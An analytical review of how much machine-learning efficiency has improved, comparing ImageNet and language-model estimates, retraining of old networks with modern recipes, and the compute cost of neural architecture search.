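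Hernandez and Brown also list the final accuracy of some of the networks they trained. The accuracies below come from those runs and are mostly lower than the figures the networks' designers published.

| Network | Final top-5 accuracy | Operations to match AlexNet (10^15) | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 266.1 | 1x |
| SqueezeNet v1.1 | 80.6% | 73.1 | 3.6x |
| VGG-11 | 86.8% | 367.7 | 0.7x |
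| GoogLeNet | 88.0% | 61.4 | 4.3x |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 118.6 | 2.2x |

SqueezeNet saved more compute than ResNet-50 in reaching AlexNet's accuracy, but its final accuracy was less than two points above AlexNet's. VGG-11 cut AlexNet's top-5 error by more than a third, but a list of efficiency records leaves it out because it took more compute to match AlexNet. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 may not have held the accuracy record when they appeared, but they show that a design can add a good deal of accuracy while needing more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

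### Halving times at different targets

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an easy target makes methods look less important, because early networks can reach it by using more compute. With a hard target, nearly all the gain seems to come from methods. To show the size of the effect, they report how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy to halve.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
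|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that threshold-based estimates can differ by a factor of about ten, but that factor depends on the last row of the table. The halving time falls by only about 30% from the 60% accuracy threshold to the 84% threshold.

The paper doesn't explain how the table was calculated, but the fitted equation gives the first four values to within a tenth of a month if the number of images stays at AlexNet's and the methods are those of 2017. The yearly gain in effective compute alone would halve the compute needed every 8.1 months at any accuracy. The smaller yearly gain in effective data raises the maximum accuracy that a given number of images allows. This hardly matters well below the maximum, but just below it a network needs an enormous amount of compute to gain the last fraction of a point, so raising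 the maximum even slightly saves a lot of compute.

For most of the period, 88% is above the highest accuracy the equation allows with AlexNet's images. That limit is 87.6% for the methods of 2021 and reaches 88% only in about 2023. The halving time of 0.67 months in the 88% row would then describe a compute requirement that has just become finite and is falling very fast from an extreme value, much like the bottom rows of the invented table. No one could expect that pace to last.

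The halving time also varies between rows only because of the coefficient on the year in effective data, whose interval includes zero. If that coefficient were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every accuracy below the ceiling. The argument about thresholds is right in principle, but the ImageNet fit gives only weak evidence of how much they matter in practice.

The choice of target can't by itself explain the gap between nine and 16 months. Hernandez and Brown's target was 2.7 points of top-5 accuracy below the original single AlexNet, which scored 59.3% top-1, so the target probably lies a little below 60% top-1. At 60%, the fitted equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half the roughly 16 months it should give if the low target explained the gap.

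The check at a higher accuracy target leads to the same conclusion. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of about 76%, and the fitted equation predicts that raising the target from 60% to 76% shortens the halving time by only about half a month. Their two figures are much too rough to detect a difference that small.

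The interval around the fitted rate is wide enough for chance to account for the rest of the gap. The two studies also count different things, because the nearly uniform settings in Hernandez and Brown's experiment exclude most later improvements in training recipes, while the fitted equation includes them in its year term.

In machine translation, the harder target seems to give the faster rate. Hernandez and Brown compared the 2017 Transformer with two earlier systems. The Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. It matched GNMT, a stronger 2016 system, with 9 times less, a doubling every four months. However, the GNMT comparison covers one year and the Seq2Seq comparison three, so the different periods may also explain the difference in rates.

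The fitted equation also gives frontier advance, measured as the rise in accuracy at fixed compute and images. With AlexNet's inputs, it predicts 60.7% for the methods of 2012 and 79.8% for those of 2021, a rise of 19 points. With a thousand times the compute, the figures are 75.0% and 84.7%, a rise of just under 10 points. The halving time from the compute term is the same in both cases, but the larger network gains fewer points because it starts closer to the accuracy ceiling. Catch-up and frontier rates also give different estimates of returns to research, because the growth rate of efficiency is one of the two quantities in that calculation.

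### Accuracy that no earlier method had reached

Hernandez and Brown believe that the 44x figure may strongly understate progress. They can measure gains only after some system has reached the target accuracy. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, so the measurement leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Including it would require estimating how much compute earlier systems would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think the amount would be large but don't estimate it.

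Hernandez and Brown illustrate the argument with Go. They suggest that simply enlarging DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. The gain over the older alternative, brute-force search through every possibility, is astronomical. They infer that efficiency on a task may often improve faster before anyone has solved it than afterwards, and suggest that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more.

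On ImageNet, a series that tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy shows a 2.2-fold saving for ResNet-50. A series that uses ResNet-50's accuracy as the target starts with ResNet-50 and shows EfficientNet's later savings. Neither series counts ResNet-50's gain in accuracy, which AlexNet might never have matched with any amount of training.

So the direction of the bias is fairly clear, but its size isn't. The factors of 100 and 1,000 are judgements, and a comparison with brute force can justify almost any number. Hernandez and Brown recognise this and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute when a ratio becomes too large to mean much. A fitted equation doesn't avoid the problem, because its finite figure for what AlexNet's methods would need to reach 80% is an extrapolation. Nobody has trained an enlarged AlexNet to that accuracy.

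### Gains that grow with scale

Nobody has traced full curves for old and new image classifiers over a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues have done so for language models over part of the range. They measure loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better, and subtract 1.9, their estimate of the unavoidable loss. The remainder falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM.

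The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), or roughly C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The advantage therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C, which is why the measured advantage is larger at the harder of the two targets. The two fitted lines would cross at about 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice, but that is a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fit.

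Most other changes they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. A Transformer they rebuilt with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's. Changing the optimiser made little difference to the exponent either. The other exception, which they calculated from published formulas, was the rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text. The earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues, put most additional compute into the network, while the later Chinchilla rule divides it about equally. The penalty for following the earlier rule first shrinks and then grows as compute rises, reaching a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

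They add published estimates for techniques they didn't test and extrapolate to a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. They conclude that groups with large budgets have gained much more from new methods than groups with small budgets.

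The large figure is very sensitive to the exponents. Widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the lines aren't fixed at a measured point, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The experiments are good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, at least for this one design change, but they give little support for any particular total.

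Growth in compute can raise measured efficiency even when the methods stay the same, which affects every yearly rate in this field. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, and assume that compute grows every year. With no change in methods, the efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twofold relative to ordinary Transformers. The whole 63% comes from the growth in compute, because the advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

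*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, reached the opposite view of scale. The researchers tried versions of their equation in which the exponents improve each year. With only this kind of progress, the equation predicted new models roughly as well as one with no progress. When they also allowed methods to multiply effective inputs, the multiplier accounted for nearly all the progress. The exponents changed by around 0.001 to 0.01 a year, which the researchers judged negligible.

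Small changes in exponents can still matter. The LSTM and Transformer exponents differ by only 0.026, but over many factors of ten in compute, that difference produces most of the extrapolated gain. The two studies define their exponents differently, so the values can't be compared directly. A gradual yearly change is also a poor description of a single switch from one design to another. Controlled experiments are a more direct test.

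*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T. It offers an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T. When T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. When T is 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. If this model is right, better methods stop helping soon after compute stops growing.

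The same paper gives a reason for doubt, since researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. With a fixed budget, they might look for better small-scale methods instead, as some academic groups already do. The CIFAR-10 speed records suggest that such methods exist.

Scale also affects which methods people notice. In the invented example, a researcher who tested both methods with one unit of compute would reject the new one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers who can't afford large tests may miss such methods. The 44-fold figure comes from training runs of under 10^18 operations, so it may understate what the largest groups gained.

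### Catch-up rates in language models

Recent estimates of catch-up for language models range from about 2x to 60x a year.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Fall per year | Halving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match the LSTM, extrapolated from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 11 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training time to reach GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5x | 9 months | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
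| Compute to match a model's pretraining result, fitted to published models | 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 8 months | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, as Gundlach and colleagues cite it |
| Compute to match a benchmark score, median | 2023–2025 | 16x | 3 months | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) |
| The same, weighted by judgement | 2023–2025 | 60x | 2 months | MIRI |

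The GPT-2 row comes from a 700-fold fall in training time over seven years. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its loss is now easy to match, as AlexNet's accuracy was by 2019. The paper attributes the whole fall to algorithms but gives no source or calculation. If part of the fall came from faster chips, or from software that uses them better, the number of operations fell less. The match with ImageNet's nine-month halving time is probably a coincidence.

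The two highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its analysis uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The line gives the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median rate is 16x a year, and a mean weighted by the author's judgement is 60x.

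These figures are so much higher partly because they include post-training as well as pretraining. In post-training, developers train a model further on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers, which can raise benchmark scores a lot for little extra compute. A better comparison is therefore with estimates for the whole process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two, 3.5x from one study and 10x from another.

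In the LessWrong comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author accepted that some of the trend lines start with models like xAI's Grok, but replied that lines without those models were also steep, at 16x to 26x a year. One commenter found such rates plausible for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but thought they overstated catch-up in ability. Developers of later models may have trained more directly for the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training text. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The author saw reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, but considered the other two objections important limitations.

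Reasoning matters most for the comparison with image classification because it can let a model reach a fixed score with less training compute while using more compute per answer. A count of training operations leaves out that increase. On ImageNet, the networks that cut training compute most also needed fewer operations per image than AlexNet, so this problem doesn't affect Hernandez and Brown's measure of the training compute saved in matching AlexNet's accuracy.

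In a February 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI thought that the training compute for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. For the year ahead, MIRI's author expects a rate of about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

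## Old networks retrained with modern methods

A network's ImageNet score depends on its training recipe as well as its design. The recipe includes the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, data augmentation, regularisation and number of epochs. Designers usually train a new network with a recent recipe, then compare its score with one that an older network got from an older recipe. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation can't separate the effects of recipe and design, because both improve with the year. Researchers can separate them by experiment, either by training an old design with a newer recipe or by changing the design and keeping the recipe.

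### One change at a time

Most of these experiments start from ResNet, the design that won the 2015 contest. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) added known improvements one after another to the 50-layer version, ResNet-50. Its designers had reported a top-1 accuracy of 75.3%.

| Change | Top-1 accuracy | Gain in points | Extra training compute |
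|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 120 epochs | 75.87% | | |
| Larger batches, with settings to suit them | 76.21% | 0.34 | none |
| Three small design changes (ResNet-D) | 77.16% | 0.95 | 13% per image |
| Smooth decline in the learning rate | 77.91% | 0.75 | none |
| Label smoothing | 78.31% | 0.40 | none |
| Mixup | 79.15% | 0.84 | 200 epochs instead of 120 |
| Distillation | 79.29% | 0.14 | a larger second network |

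Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100% to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. In distillation, a network learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, in this case a 152-layer ResNet. The larger network needs nearly three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, so training it would take more computation than the whole ResNet-50 run, for a gain of 0.14 points.

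The design changes gave 0.95 of the 3.42 points, and the training recipe gave the other 2.47 (72%). About 1.5 points from the recipe needed no extra compute. With all the changes, ResNet-50 outscored newer designs of similar size trained with standard recipes, such as DenseNet-201 (77.42%) and SE-ResNeXt-50 (78.90%).

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, ran a similar sequence on a 200-layer ResNet.

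| Change | Top-1 accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 90 epochs | 79.0% | |
| Smooth decline in the learning rate | 79.3% | 0.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.1% | 0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% | 1.3 |
| Skipping random layers in training | 80.6% | 0.2 |
| Random distortions of training images | 81.0% | 0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
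| Lower weight decay | 82.2% | 1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (design) | 82.9% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-D (design) | 83.4% | 0.5 |

The recipe contributed 3.2 points and the design 1.2, so the recipe's share was again about three quarters. But the gains in the last column depend heavily on the order of the steps. Training for 350 epochs at first lowered accuracy because the network memorised its training images. It helped only after safeguards against memorising were added. One of those safeguards is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Reducing it gained 1.5 points here. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the same change lowered accuracy by one point when the network had no other safeguards and raised it by half a point when the network had three.

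The extra epochs in this sequence take 3.9 times the compute of the original run. It would be misleading to count them only as a half-point loss in accuracy, or to treat the later gains as if they required no extra compute.

The gain from a design change also depends on the training recipe. The ResNet-D changes added 0.95 points to ResNet-50's accuracy with the 2018 baseline recipe. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) trained both versions with three stronger recipes, and the gain fell to 0.6 points at 100 epochs, 0.4 at 300 and 0.3 at 600.

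Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with one recipe, varying only the random choices such as the starting parameters. The scores ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Chance could therefore also explain gains of one or two tenths of a point in either sequence, but not gains of a point or more.

### A larger change of design

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, found a larger role for design. They wanted to know why Vision Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, so they changed ResNet-50 step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, a Vision Transformer that processes the image in small windows. Before changing the design, they trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs instead of 90, with a newer optimiser and stronger augmentation, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

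"A ConvNet for the 2020s" (2022) retrained ResNet-50 with a modern recipe, then kept that recipe and made about a dozen design changes to the network. These changes raised accuracy to 82.0%, while operations per image rose only from 4.1 to 4.5 billion. The resulting network, ConvNeXt-T, scored higher than the Swin Transformer of the same size (81.3%), although it doesn't use attention, the operation that defines a Transformer. Researchers had studied each change separately over the previous decade but had not combined them.

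Some of the steps worked only together. Switching to a different kind of filter nearly halved the operations but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Widening the layers then used the saved operations and raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

| Experiment | Points from recipe | Points from design | Recipe's share | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 72% | 120 to 200 |
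| Bello and colleagues, ResNet-200 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 73% | 90 to 350 |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 46% | 90 to 300 |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-200 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 54% | 90 to 300 |

The recipe's share is lower for Liu and colleagues mainly because they changed much more of the design. The order of changes also affects the split. Bello and colleagues and Liu and colleagues changed the recipe first, which probably increases its share, because a design change tends to add less once the recipe is better. By contrast, He and colleagues made most of their recipe changes after the design changes. Testing two designs with each of two recipes gives a fairer split. Wightman and colleagues report such scores for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, a later design with almost the same number of operations. The networks scored 76.1% and 77.6% with their original recipes, and 79.8% and 80.4% with the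 300-epoch recipe. The recipe accounts for 3.7 of the 4.3 points gained if it changes first and 2.8 if the design changes first, an average of about 76%.

### Counting the compute in ResNet-50's gain

The 300-epoch recipe uses more than three times the compute of the original, so some of the recipe's share is really compute. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion multiply-adds per image, or 8.2 billion operations. With the usual factor of 3 for training, 90 epochs of 1.28 million images take

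8.2 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 = 2.8 × 10^18 operations.

Wightman and colleagues designed training recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs for ResNet-50 and kept its architecture unchanged. The 100-epoch recipe uses training images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which roughly halves the operations per image. They also applied the recipes to the deeper ResNets from 2015 without adjusting any settings.

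| Network | Recipe | Training operations (10^18) | Relative to the original | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original, 90 epochs | 2.8 | 1 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 epochs, small images | 1.6 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 300 epochs | 9.5 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 600 epochs | 18.9 | 6.7 | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 100 epochs, small images | 3.1 | 1.1 | 79.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 100 epochs, small images | 4.5 | 1.6 | 80.6% |

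The original row uses the score of a widely used copy of ResNet-50 in the PyTorch software library, which is 0.8 points above the designers' own score. The best recipe scored 4.3 points higher than that copy and used 6.7 times the compute. Two of those points came from the 100-epoch recipe, which needed 43% less compute than the original. About 0.4 of the two points came from showing the network a slightly larger part of each test image, which isn't a training improvement. That leaves at least 1.6 points from the better recipe alone.

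The other 2.3 points took twelve times the compute of the 100-epoch recipe, and half of that compute went to the last 0.6 points. Bello and colleagues found that extra epochs made ResNet-200 worse when it was trained with an older recipe, so the extra compute helped only because of the new methods.

Training a small network for longer is also a poor use of compute. ResNet-101 with the 100-epoch recipe takes about as much compute to train as the original ResNet-50 run and scores 3.7 points higher. ResNet-152 slightly beats ResNet-50's best result with less than a quarter of the training compute. So if depth can vary, most of the 4.3-point gain remains at equal training compute. But deeper networks need more compute to run, and ResNet-101 uses almost twice as many operations per image as ResNet-50.

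### Newer designs against a retrained ResNet-50

Most papers on new designs compare them with older networks' published scores. Retraining the old network often removes most of the new design's lead. The table compares ResNet-50 with four newer networks that use about the same number of operations per image. In the last column, every network trains for 300 epochs, and ResNet-50 uses the recipe that Wightman and colleagues tuned for it.

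| Newer network | Lead over the original ResNet-50 | Lead over the retrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer | 3.7 points | 0.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5.9 points | 2.2 points |

All four newer networks are still ahead after the old networks are retrained, so the designs did improve. However, between half and seven eighths of each original lead came from the training recipe, including its extra epochs.

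A recipe can suit one design better than another, so giving both networks the same recipe is not a neutral test. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6%. With a recipe of the same length tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%. The DeiT-S figure in the table comes from giving each network its own best recipe. The fairness of that comparison still depends on the tuning, since nobody can try every recipe on every design. Some newer networks also scored lower with the ResNet-50 recipes. ViT-B, a larger Vision Transformer, fell from a published score of 81.8% to 80.4% with the 600-epoch recipe. He and colleagues similarly found that distillation helped ResNet-50 but lowered the accuracy of two other designs.

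*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) compares convolutional networks with Transformers in very large training runs. It notes that many papers on Vision Transformers use the original ResNet as their baseline. Smith, Brock and colleagues trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on a Google collection of about four billion images. Their largest network scored 90.3% after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that the Vision Transformer ViT-g/14, which scored 90.2%, would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips.

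This is evidence that the Vision Transformer's advantage doesn't grow with compute, at least over a good convolutional network. But it doesn't show that a ResNet from 2015 would have matched the Vision Transformer. The ranking also depends on the chip. Smith and colleagues designed their networks for TPU-v4, and they estimate that training on the older TPU-v3 would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250"), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

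### A digit reader from 1989

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy ran the same kind of experiment on a much older network. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained this small convolutional network in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 images, and misclassified 5.0% of its 2,007 test images. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to the same size. His copy of the network misclassified 82 test images, or 4.1%.

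He then changed the training method one step at a time without adding images. Replacing the old error measure with the one now standard for classification raised the number of mistakes to 87, though the network now fitted its training images perfectly. A modern optimiser reduced mistakes to 72, and shifting the training images by up to a pixel reduced them to 43. Adding dropout and switching to simpler artificial neurons brought them down to 32. Overall, mistakes fell by 61%.

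The improved network needed no more time per prediction, but training it took more compute. Karpathy increased the number of passes through the training images from 23 to 80, about 3.5 times as many. He estimated that this would have lengthened the original three days of training in 1989 to almost twelve. He also found that extra passes alone hardly helped the original version, in agreement with Bello and colleagues' results on ImageNet.

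Karpathy also tried adding data, so his results cover all four combinations of old and new methods with few and many images.

| Mistakes on 2,007 test images | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Changing the methods first removes 50 mistakes, and adding the extra images then removes 8 more. In the reverse order, the images remove 28 and the methods 30. Averaged over the two orders, methods account for 69% of the improvement and data for 31%. The data share includes a good deal of extra compute, because the run with old methods and 50,000 images made 100 passes and processed about 30 times as many images as the original.

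Karpathy knew which ideas had worked in the 33 years since, and he checked each step against the same small test set, so his result probably overstates the benefit of modern methods a little. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks, has students repeat the exercise and try modern methods that don't slow the finished network down.

### What retraining does to measured progress

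Retraining old networks reduces the measured progress from old to new designs. Hernandez and Brown's 13-month doubling time for inference efficiency rests on EfficientNet-b0 matching the original ResNet-50 with a tenth of the operations per image. With the 600-epoch recipe, however, ResNet-50 scores 80.4% and EfficientNet-b0 77.0%. The larger EfficientNet-b2 matches 80.4% with about a quarter of ResNet-50's operations. A fourfold saving over the same three and a half years is a doubling every 21 months.

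The recipe suited ResNet-50 better than the EfficientNets, but this can't explain much of the difference, since EfficientNet-B2's published score with its own recipe was 80.1%. The saving in operations might not make the network faster to run. Bello and colleagues compared a ResNet with a larger EfficientNet of the same accuracy, 84.0%. The ResNet needed 1.8 times as many operations, but each training step was 2.7 times faster on Google's chips because the EfficientNet spends more of its time moving data in and out of memory.

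Because Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations, newer training recipes raise only the scores of newer networks in their data. This is reasonable for measuring how much the field's methods improved, since a recipe is a method, but it is misleading if readers take the algorithms' share to mean new designs. Adding the retrained ResNets with the date 2015 would count 2021 recipes as 2015 methods and shrink the estimated yearly progress. Dating them 2021 would avoid this, but the year would no longer describe the design.

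The fitted equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the yearly progress comes from recipes. At the original ResNet-50's compute, it predicts that better methods add about nine points from 2015 to 2021. ResNet-101, also a 2015 design, gained 3.7 points over ResNet-50 at nearly the same compute when trained with the 100-epoch recipe. On these figures, recipes alone account for about two fifths of the predicted gain. The true share could be higher, because ResNet-50's original score was already about four points above the equation's prediction, which left less room to improve.

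Hernandez and Brown trained the networks with nearly uniform settings, so their results come closer to a comparison of designs. However, AlexNet alone kept the older stepped learning-rate schedule instead of a smooth one. He et al. found that a similar change of schedule raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.75 percentage points without extra epochs. With the smooth schedule, AlexNet might therefore have reached the target accuracy sooner, and the 44-fold gain would have been smaller.

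Gains from better recipes may also be less general than gains from better designs. Bello and colleagues argue that training methods tend to depend more on the task than designs do, and that many of the methods they tested are of little use when a network trains on hundreds of millions of images. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. The 600-epoch recipe raised ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on ImageNet, but when Wightman and colleagues trained the network further on five other image collections, it beat the original by only 0 to 0.7 points. He and colleagues found that their recipe clearly improved object detection, but that most of its steps slightly reduced accuracy at labelling every pixel in an image. Bello and colleagues had better results with a 152-layer ResNet, which improved by about two points or more on each of five other tasks.

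## Compute spent on search and tuning

The designs and recipes in these comparisons came out of many trial runs, which the efficiency estimates don't include. Hernandez and Brown list this among the main limitations of their study. They expected architecture search to widen the gap between the compute used in a final run and the compute used to develop a network, but they didn't estimate by how much. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks found by architecture search from their data because they thought compute would affect accuracy differently in those networks. EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold gain, came from such a search.

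### How a search works

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described the method that later architecture searches at Google built on. A small neural network, the controller, generates descriptions of other networks and learns from how well they perform. Zoph and Le ran it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, in a four-step loop.

1. For each layer, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it.
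2. The program builds that network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 images.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 other images. The best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed, is the controller's reward.
4. The program adjusts the controller's parameters so that choices with high rewards become more likely, and the loop starts again.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. They then took the best one, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings, and trained it in full. Its error was 3.65%, while the best hand-designed network in their comparison had 3.46%.

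Searching for an architecture directly on ImageNet would have taken far more compute than searching on CIFAR-10. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a small block of layers, called a cell, and stacked copies of the best one to build NASNet, a large ImageNet network. NASNet reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28% fewer operations per image.

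*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the same cells but replaced the controller with evolution, producing AmoebaNet. The program holds 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the best with one small random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest of the 100. *MnasNet* (2018) describes a search that ran directly on ImageNet, trained each candidate for only five epochs, and rewarded speed on a phone as well as accuracy.

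### What the searches cost

The usual unit is the GPU-day, one GPU working for a day.

| Search | Candidates | Training for each | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 50 epochs, CIFAR-10 | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 GPU-days |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 20 epochs, CIFAR-10 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 GPU-days |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 25 epochs, CIFAR-10 | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 3,150 GPU-days |
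| MnasNet | about 8,000 | 5 epochs, ImageNet | 64 Google TPUs, 4.5 days | 288 TPU-days |

These units aren't equal, since the NASNet team used a faster GPU than the other two, so a count of operations is more useful. Zoph and Le's GPUs could do at most about 4.3 trillion operations a second. If they ran at a third of that speed, as OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, the search took about 3 × 10^21 operations, about 6,000 times as many as AlexNet's training run.

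For MnasNet, the training schedule gives a better estimate. The search trained 8,000 candidates for five epochs each, a total of 40,000 passes through ImageNet. If the average candidate needed as many operations per image as EfficientNet-b0, the search took about 6 × 10^19 operations by Hernandez and Brown's counting method, or 225 AlexNet training runs.

Published figures for search compute are sometimes inconsistent. The NASNet paper lists the first two figures in the table in GPU-hours, although 800 GPUs running for 28 days use 22,400 GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the length of Zoph and Le's search as two weeks rather than 28 days, which would halve the compute used. *ScaleNet* (2022) reports 91,000 TPU-hours for MnasNet's search, 13 times what the MnasNet team's figures imply.

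A published compute figure also usually covers one search. Real and colleagues ran fifteen full-scale searches, five each with evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search. At 3,150 GPU-days each, these used about 47,000 GPU-days in total. The team had already tried five settings for evolution and eight for the controller.

### Cheaper searches

The early programs trained every candidate from scratch and then discarded its parameters. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, in which all candidates share one pool of parameters, so a new candidate starts with filters that earlier ones have trained. The search took under 16 hours on a single GPU. DARTS puts all the possible operations into one network, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, like ordinary parameters. Its published search time is 5 GPU-days.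 *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reduced search time to about 0.17 GPU-days, roughly 130,000 times less than Zoph and Le's search three years before, though on a much faster GPU.

Part of that saving made the search less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing parameters prevents each candidate from reaching its best performance, so its score during the search poorly predicts its final accuracy. When the DARTS team reran ENAS, it needed eight times the published search compute to reach a similar error.

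Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reran DARTS and trained its four finalists for longer. The finalist that ranked first after 100 epochs came last after 600. They therefore trained the finalists for 600 epochs before choosing one, which raised the total compute from 5 to 10 GPU-days.

Newer searches use language models to design architectures. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a total cost of $988 for 17 tasks, including $220 for the language model. At the paper's rental price, the remaining $768 bought about 23 GPU-days per task on older GPUs, more than DARTS needed. The total excludes ablations and repeated runs.

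### Search against random choice

A search is worth its compute only if it beats picking designs at random from the same options. Early papers tested this weakly. The ENAS paper compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper with 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a compute budget similar to that of DARTS and stopped weak candidates early, which let them try over 700 designs. They also tested random search with shared parameters.

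| Method | Average CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 5 |
| Random choice, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random choice, shared parameters | 2.85% | 9.7 |

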